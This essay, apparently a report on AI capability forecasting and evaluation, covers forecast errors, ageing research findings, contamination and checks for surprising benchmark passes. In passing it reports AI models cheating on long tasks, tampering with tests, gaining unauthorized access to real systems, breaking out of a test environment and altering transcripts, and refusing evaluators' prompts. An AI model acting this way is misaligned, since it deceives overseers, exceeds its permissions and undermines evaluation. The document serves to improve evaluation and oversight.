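Forecasters' largest recent miss was about how much AI speeds up AI research. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published several forecasts of this speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. That month METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert to a factor of 1.7. *AI R&D Is Accelerating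 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

It is too early to count this as a settled underestimate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and at the bottom of that range AI's own contribution would be a factor of about 1.2, as Greenblatt expected. Outsiders can't narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

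Mathematics has produced even bigger surprises, though the forecasts were less precise. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035" a week before the proof. If 2035 was their median, they were about nine years out. They may still have given 2026 a reasonable probability, but the quotation doesn't include one.

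### Forecasts that expected too much

Some of the same people have also overrated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland co-wrote, describes very fast progress. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong forum discussion, one commenter noted after GPT-5's release that the scenario required 85% on SWE-bench by the end of that month, when the best score was 75%. Another pointed out that a curve based on the scenario put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The record was still 1.5 hours the following April. Yet by November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

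Famous predictions have done worse. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of "the loudest public predictions". By September, events had settled five of them, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five such predictions can't establish an error rate, but they illustrate how much accuracy depends on the forecaster and the question.

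The 2025 survey shows a similar split outside the benchmarks. Its median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. But the forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the actual figure was about 0.6%.

Forecasters have underestimated progress most consistently on tasks with checkable answers, particularly when they judged by how hard the task looked or by an old trend. But predictions that AI would transform whole professions by a certain date have often been too early, so a blanket rule such as "double every expert's forecast" would be a mistake.

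### Published limitations that no longer hold

An evaluator who thinks a model can't do something may be remembering a paper about an earlier model. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated each experiment on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend to estimate how much of the original effect remained by the end of that period.

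| Verdict | Findings | Share | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired (a fifth of the effect or less remains) | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, overlooking facts in the middle of a long text |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Failing at questions that require two linked facts, social biases, being tricked by hidden instructions |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgement |
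| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | AI judges favouring their own work, uneven "random" numbers |

The findings that no longer hold were mostly about things models couldn't do. In 2023, for example, researchers found that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. When Queen and Zou gave recent models the same prompts, they rarely invented citations. Findings about models as judges and reviewers have held up better.

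These 50 findings are not a random sample of published findings. Widely cited failures tend to be dramatic, which leaves more room for improvement, and developers have a strong reason to fix them. Newer models may also have trained on the examples in the original papers. Some of the limitations may therefore have disappeared only on those examples. Testing the models on new questions of the same type would show whether the weakness itself is gone.

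Even with these reservations, a paper showing that models can't do something is a poor reason for a prior of 2%, unless somebody has repeated the test recently. Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings no longer held or had weakened considerably. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives an example from his own writing. In 2025 he claimed that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later he thought the claim had probably been true when he wrote it, but that AI was now close. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has an interest in this conclusion.

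A newly published paper can rely on tests of old models. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 research records, describes one that a journal accepted three days before publication. The newest model tested was already about 287 days old. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, mentions a paper from April 2026 that tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on some exam questions.

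### Setting a prior from the trend

Evaluators can correct an old expectation if they know how old it is and how fast models are improving. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Over m months, the horizon therefore grows by a factor of

2^(m / 3.6).

For an expectation formed six months ago, the factor is 2^1.67, or about 3.2. An evaluator who remembers that models could do eight-hour tasks half the time should now expect the same success rate on tasks of about 25 hours. The six months should be counted from the release of the models behind the expectation, not from when the evaluator read about them.

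To turn a time horizon into a probability, suppose that the odds of success fall by the same factor every time a task doubles in length, which is close to what METR assumes. For a model with a 50% time horizon of h and a task that takes a person time t,

odds of success = (h / t)^k.

The exponent k describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at the first length and 4 to 1 at the second, so (137/25)^k = 4 and k is about 0.8. The figures below use that value to update a 2% expectation.

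| Age of the expectation | Growth in the time horizon | Odds multiplied by | An old 2% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.6 | 3% |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 287 days | 6.1 | 4.3 | 8% |
| 12 months | 10 | 6.3 | 11% |

If the railway evaluators had formed their 2% prior six months before the test, they should have raised it to about 5%. The pass would then have raised the probability of real ability to 42% instead of 22%.

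They could also ignore the old expectation and start from the latest measurement. The railway task takes a specialist two weeks, or about 80 working hours. With a horizon of 27 hours, the formula gives a success rate of about 30%, far above the evaluators' figure. Their lower figure may be justified, since railway timetabling could be much harder for models than other two-week tasks, and earlier models had failed easier versions. But the evaluators should be able to give such a reason, because the 2025 forecasters went wrong on Cybench by relying on how hard the tasks looked.

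The level of the horizon is much less certain than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would keep the six-month growth factor between about 2.9 and 3.6. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put the success rate on the railway task anywhere from 18% to 45%. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

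A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Difficulty therefore increased much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. This supports METR's assumption for longer tasks, but few of the tasks studied were as long as the railway one.

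The trend also applies only to similar work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR's November update included tasks that need more judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a model did design a useful evaluation, the six-month factor of 3.2 would be a poor guide to how surprising that should be.

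### Could the trend itself be inflated?

Evaluators judge whether a high score reflects real ability using a prior based on the trend in earlier high scores, which is circular. If leaks, practice on the test format or lenient graders inflated those earlier scores, the prior will be too high and make the next inflated score look more credible.

A constant inflation does less harm than a growing one. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the level is wrong but the doubling time is right. If the inflation itself grows, the two rates of growth add up:

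1 / measured doubling time = 1 / true doubling time + 1 / doubling time of the inflation.

If real horizons double every 5 months and the inflation doubles every 13, evaluators would measure a doubling time of 3.6 months, as METR did, but the true growth over six months would be a factor of 2.3 instead of 3.2. This is a serious possibility, because practice on the test format greatly distorted comparisons between base models, and METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating.

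The best answer to the objection comes from tests whose solutions the models could not have seen. Two of the benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, MATH and MMLU, were public, so leaks and practice may explain part of the forecasters' error there. They are a much weaker explanation for the error on the 2025 Olympiad, which had new problems. Forecasters had thought that result the least likely. First Proof's unpublished problems support the same conclusion for research mathematics.

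Questions about future events offer even better protection against leaked answers, because nobody knows the outcomes when the model responds. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters with ten professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although people still took the top four individual places.

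These tests show that much of the progress is real, but they don't measure its speed in hours of human work, so they can't confirm the 3.6-month figure. Evaluators can allow for this by repeating the calculation with the slower rate. If real horizons double every five months, a 2% prior from six months ago becomes about 4%, and the railway pass raises the probability of real ability to 36%. That is a little below the 42% from METR's rate but well above the 22% from leaving the old prior unchanged.

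## What evaluators disclose and how they can decide

Outsiders can rarely repeat a test right away to check a surprising score, so they depend on what the developer publishes about leakage. Developers usually put this in a system card or in footnotes to the launch announcement.

### Screens in developers' own reports

The filters Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4.5 removed documents before training. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company also screened the answers. An AI auditor read each patch that a model wrote for SWE-bench and estimated the probability that the model had memorized it. Copied code and distinctive comments raised the estimate, but the auditor discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate rule flagged comments that matched word for word. If the screen flagged a problem for any model in the comparison, Anthropic removed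 that problem from every model's score.

Anthropic recalculated the scores at every threshold instead of choosing one. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead throughout, on all three versions of the benchmark, according to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's summary of the card. That is good evidence that copied patches don't explain the lead. It is weaker evidence about the model's absolute score, because a patch that resembles the official one is usually correct, so the screen mostly removes successes. For example, a model that memorized nothing and solves 400 of 500 tasks would fall from 80% to 78.3% if the screen wrongly flagged 10% of its correct patches and none of its wrong ones. The screen also misses a model that has memorized the idea behind a fix but writes its own code.

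Anthropic compared models' scores on the original questions in CharXiv, a test about scientific charts, with their scores on altered versions. All the models scored slightly higher on the altered questions, so memorization probably mattered little, unless those questions were easier. Anthropic left out the results for MMMU-Pro, another test that uses images, because equivalent variants were hard to make and it couldn't quantify the effect of contamination.

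Other announcements disclose less. Ganhotra quotes a footnote in the Claude Opus 4.7 announcement stating that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in the same family of benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement marks the model's SWE-Bench Pro score with an asterisk and a note that labs had seen evidence of memorization. Google's filter searches for the text of the tests before training, so it doesn't produce a second score without the suspicious items.

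Even the flagged share alone would help. If a model's score is S and the screen flags a share f of the problems, its score on the rest must lie between

(S − f) / (1 − f) and S / (1 − f),

within the limits of 0 and 100%. For a score of 80% with 10% of problems flagged, the range is 78% to 89%. An asterisk without a number gives no range at all.

Developers also report scores on benchmarks that nobody else can see. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its "Expert-SWE (Internal)" benchmark, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but didn't describe the tasks or how it had vetted them. Private tasks are less likely to have leaked, but outsiders can't check the grader for faults.

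Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail: the results of manual review, any requirements hidden in the tests, the leakage checks, and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. *The Benchmark Ceiling* points out that publishing procedures strengthens a benchmark but publishing test items weakens it. The two positions are compatible. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are already public, so publishing a verdict on each would reveal little. For a private benchmark, the developer could publish the procedure and show the items only to an outside auditor.

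### What 38 documents disclosed

In August 2026, Angulo and colleagues measured how much evaluators disclose. They divided contamination into five types by the safeguard each one gets past.

| Type | What reaches the model | Railway example | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, even if reworded | The task and its solution on a public website | Keep the item private |
| Derivative | The documents behind the item | A published report on the slow program that describes the fix | Check the sources, or write items that combine several |
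| Temporal | An outcome that settled the question later | Delay figures for a timetable whose delays the model has to predict | Ask about things still unknown at the cutoff |
| Distributional | Many items with the same pattern | Thousands of exercises in speeding up schedulers | Alter the item but keep the skill it tests |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | The rewrite in the code's version history | Isolate the model and read the run |

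A private test set prevents only the first type. The fourth includes semantic duplicates and some of what other researchers regard as legitimate practice.

Two coders from outside the design team examined system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. For the first capability score in each document's main text, they recorded whether the document fully reported, only mentioned or omitted each item of information. An author who had done no coding settled disputed entries. The disclosure figures below cover 38 documents, except in the last row, which covers the 21 in which the model had some way to obtain an answer during the test. The agreement figures come from 29 documents that the coders assessed after a pilot.

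| Information | Fully reported | At least mentioned | Coders agreed | Agreement beyond chance (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 92% | 48% | 0.10 |
| Direct contamination | 5% | 21% | 69% | 0.33 |
| Derivative | 0% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Temporal | 8% | 16% | 83% | 0.31 |
| Distributional | 8% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Acquired | 5% | 38% | 55% | 0.24 |

None of the documents addressed all five types. The elicitation budget is the effort that evaluators put into getting a good result. A full report includes the harness and its version, the spending limit, the number of attempts and how the evaluators combined them. Without these details, an earlier failure is a poor basis for calling a later success surprising, because the first team may have stopped sooner.

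The last column shows Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. If two coders each mark 90% of documents "absent" at random, they will agree 82% of the time, but kappa will be about 0. The zeros for derivative and distributional contamination arose this way, since almost every entry was "absent". Lopsided data doesn't explain the low kappa for acquired contamination, because agreement was also poor on a measure designed for such data. Ten of the 18 remaining disagreements about acquired contamination were over whether the question applied to the document.

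The coders named the same benchmark in only 25 of 35 documents, so some of their disagreements may come from reading about different tests. When one coder reassessed five documents, the agreement with their own earlier codes was 0.84, which suggests that individual inconsistency was a smaller problem.

The 13% figure is rough because it represents only five documents, and chance alone would allow a true rate of about 4% to 28%. Half of all the documents came from seven organizations that reuse their own templates, which widens the range further. The finding that no document covered all five types is more reliable, because each document only had to miss one type and almost none covered derivative contamination.

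System cards disclosed the least, but the method put them at a disadvantage. A card may describe dozens of tests, and a careful leakage analysis like the one for Mythos Preview would not count if it concerned a score later in the document. Angulo and colleagues propose a short form for each published score. Evaluators could answer "unknown" if they said whether the information was unverifiable, unchecked or confidential.

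### An order of checks

Evaluators with a surprising pass of their own can do more than read. When several independent checks could each end the inquiry, the expected cost is lowest if evaluators run first the check with the highest value of

chance that the check ends the inquiry / cost of the check.

In the original railway example, the probability of grader error after the pass was 14%, and the probability of leakage during the test was about 25%. Stricter tests that catch nine in ten grader errors have a 13% chance of exposing a wrong program and might take two hours. Reading the transcript has a 23% chance of revealing a leak but might take eight hours. The tests should come first, because each hour spent on them adds about six percentage points to the chance of finding a problem, compared with about three for the transcript.

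The formula can't fully determine the order of the checks, because some checks improve later ones. For example, a search for earlier solutions takes longer to yield a useful result, but evaluators can learn from it what a fresh variant has to avoid.

| Check, in order | Explanation it tests | What would count against ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify the answer independently | Grader error | An input on which the program fails |
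| 2. Read the run, and count the attempts | Test-time leakage, grader gaming, selective reporting | The model opened a solution or tampered with the tests, or many unreported attempts failed |
| 3. Search for prior solutions | Contamination | An earlier solution that shares odd details with the model's |
| 4. Rerun without tools that could supply the answer | Test-time leakage | Repeated failure in a sealed environment |
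| 5. Try fresh variants | Memorization, narrow practice | Failure on variants that people find no harder |
| 6. Have outsiders repeat the test | Mistakes and selection by the first team | Failure with the same model, harness and budget |

An independent check shouldn't reuse the first grader's assumptions. For example, someone could run the railway program on a month of real line closures and count the cancelled trains. If the program fails, the model didn't solve the task, although a nearly correct program may still show more ability than the evaluators expected.

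Reading a run's transcript matters more as tasks get longer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. According to URIBurner's summary of the report, at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. Like the failure rates for published claims, this percentage is calculated only from apparent successes.

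Automated searches of transcripts can miss whole groups of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A model may also be able to change the transcripts. Angulo and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which models broke out of a test environment and investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. Evaluators should therefore keep a second log that the model can't reach.

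Evaluators can do part of the search for prior solutions before the test by noting which tasks have public ones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that METR has acknowledged public solutions exist for about 34% of the tasks (64) in HCAST, a collection that supplies many of the tasks for its time horizons. It is unclear how many of those 64 METR used in its measurements. If evaluators find an earlier solution, a model's pass on that task loses most of its value as evidence of ability.

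A rerun in a sealed environment takes little staff time, since it can run overnight. The evaluators should leave the model any documentation that an honest engineer would need, or it may fail only because that information is missing. One failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. But if an able model would pass 80% of the time, the chance of three independent failures in a row is only 0.8%.

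Evaluators also have to confirm that the test environment is isolated from the internet. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The simplest precaution is to try to reach an outside address from the test machine before the run starts.

Evaluators turn to fresh variants late because good ones take a lot of work to write. Angulo and colleagues advise evaluators to decide before scoring which changes leave the tested skill intact, and to report results for both the original and the altered items. This stops a team from discarding variants because the model failed them. Evaluators can also usefully write variants that differ from the original by varying amounts. One might keep the same railway but change the rules, another might use a tram network, and a third might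 use a hospital's operating theatres. The point at which the model starts to fail indicates how much the evaluators can claim.

Repeating a test is slow for outsiders and depends on the developer's cooperation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organizations couldn't fully test Claude Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100%, so outsiders who failed to reproduce a Fable 5 result there would have been testing Opus 4.8. Outsiders need to record which model answered each prompt, because a failed repetition is evidence against a model's ability only if that model gave the answers.

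Evaluators will sometimes have to decide before they finish the list. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR couldn't use those tasks to set an upper limit on the model's ability. It judged the results consistent with a roughly normal step along the trend, partly based on extra information from Anthropic, and concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident answer would take more time, tests and information.

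### When a 20% chance is enough to act

What evaluators should do about an unexpected ability depends on both how likely it is to be real and how much harm each possible mistake would cause. Suppose a model unexpectedly passes a test of breaking into railway signalling systems, and after quick checks the evaluators give a 20% chance that the ability is real. They estimate that if it is real, releasing the model without precautions would cause $50 million of damage. Restricting access for a month and warning railway operators would cost $2 million and prevent 60% of that damage.

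If p is the probability that the ability is real, r the share of harm that the precautions prevent, H the harm and C the cost of the precautions, then the precautions are worthwhile when

p × r × H > C.

Here the left side is 0.2 × 0.6 × $50 million, or $6 million, which is three times the $2 million cost. The precautions would be worth taking at any probability above 2/(0.6 × 50), or about 6.7%.

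Evaluators need a different standard for announcing publicly that the model can break into signalling systems. If a false announcement would damage their credibility four times as much as a true one would improve it, they should make the announcement only when the probability that it is true is above 80%. At 20%, it would probably be false. They can still truthfully say that the model passed once, that they don't know why, and that they have restricted access while they find out.

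The evaluators can then keep the precautions in place while the expensive checks continue. If the model failed a fresh variant as informative as the tram task in the earlier example, the probability would drop from 20% to about 7%, just above the level at which the precautions are worthwhile. A second, independent failure would lower it to about 2%, and the evaluators could lift the precautions.

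### The cost of dismissing a real success

Dismissing a real ability is most dangerous when the case for a model's safety rests on what it can't do. Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training.

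In simplified form,

risk = P(ability) × P(harm | ability).

With weak safeguards, a model that had the ability might cause serious harm 10% of the time. Evaluators who thought there was a 2% chance that the model had the ability would put the risk of harm at 0.2%. If they had wrongly dismissed a success that should have raised their estimate to 20%, the risk would really be 2%. The mistake makes them underestimate the risk tenfold whatever the safeguards are, but if stronger safeguards cut the 10% to 0.1%, even the correct figure would be only 0.02%.

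Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its misalignment argument by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the skills needed to cause harm without being noticed. It lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Surprising successes are among the few early signs of either. If Anthropic had dismissed such a sign, METR's reviewers might not have seen it, because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions.

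Judgements about what a model can't do sometimes rest on little evidence. In February 2026, when Anthropic assessed whether its models could automate research, the models had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes. The sample was small, and colleagues are likely to share blind spots.

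In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgements are consistent. An early warning threshold is of little use if a company waits until it is nearly certain before treating the threshold as crossed.

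### The cost of false alarms

Acting on a 20% chance means four out of five alarms will be false. In the signalling example, ten such alarms would cost $20 million and prevent an expected $60 million of damage, so the policy still prevents more damage than it costs. But this holds only if people respond to the tenth alarm as they did to the first. If railway operators stop taking the warnings seriously and the share of harm prevented falls from 60% to 10%, each alarm prevents an expected $1 million of damage for the same $2 million. The probability needed to justify precautions then rises from 6.7% to 40%.

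False alarms also take time from specialists who could investigate the next result, and they make it easier for a developer to dismiss a correct warning. Evaluators can limit the damage by starting with precautions that require few resources and are easy to reverse, warning only the people who can act, and giving a probability with each warning. If they later report how each case turned out, operators can check whether warnings given a 20% probability come true about a fifth of the time.

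Broad precautions can make it harder to detect a false alarm. Fable 5's safeguards applied to outside testers as well as to possible attackers. A developer that restricts a model because of one surprising pass should therefore arrange supervised access for the people who will repeat the test.
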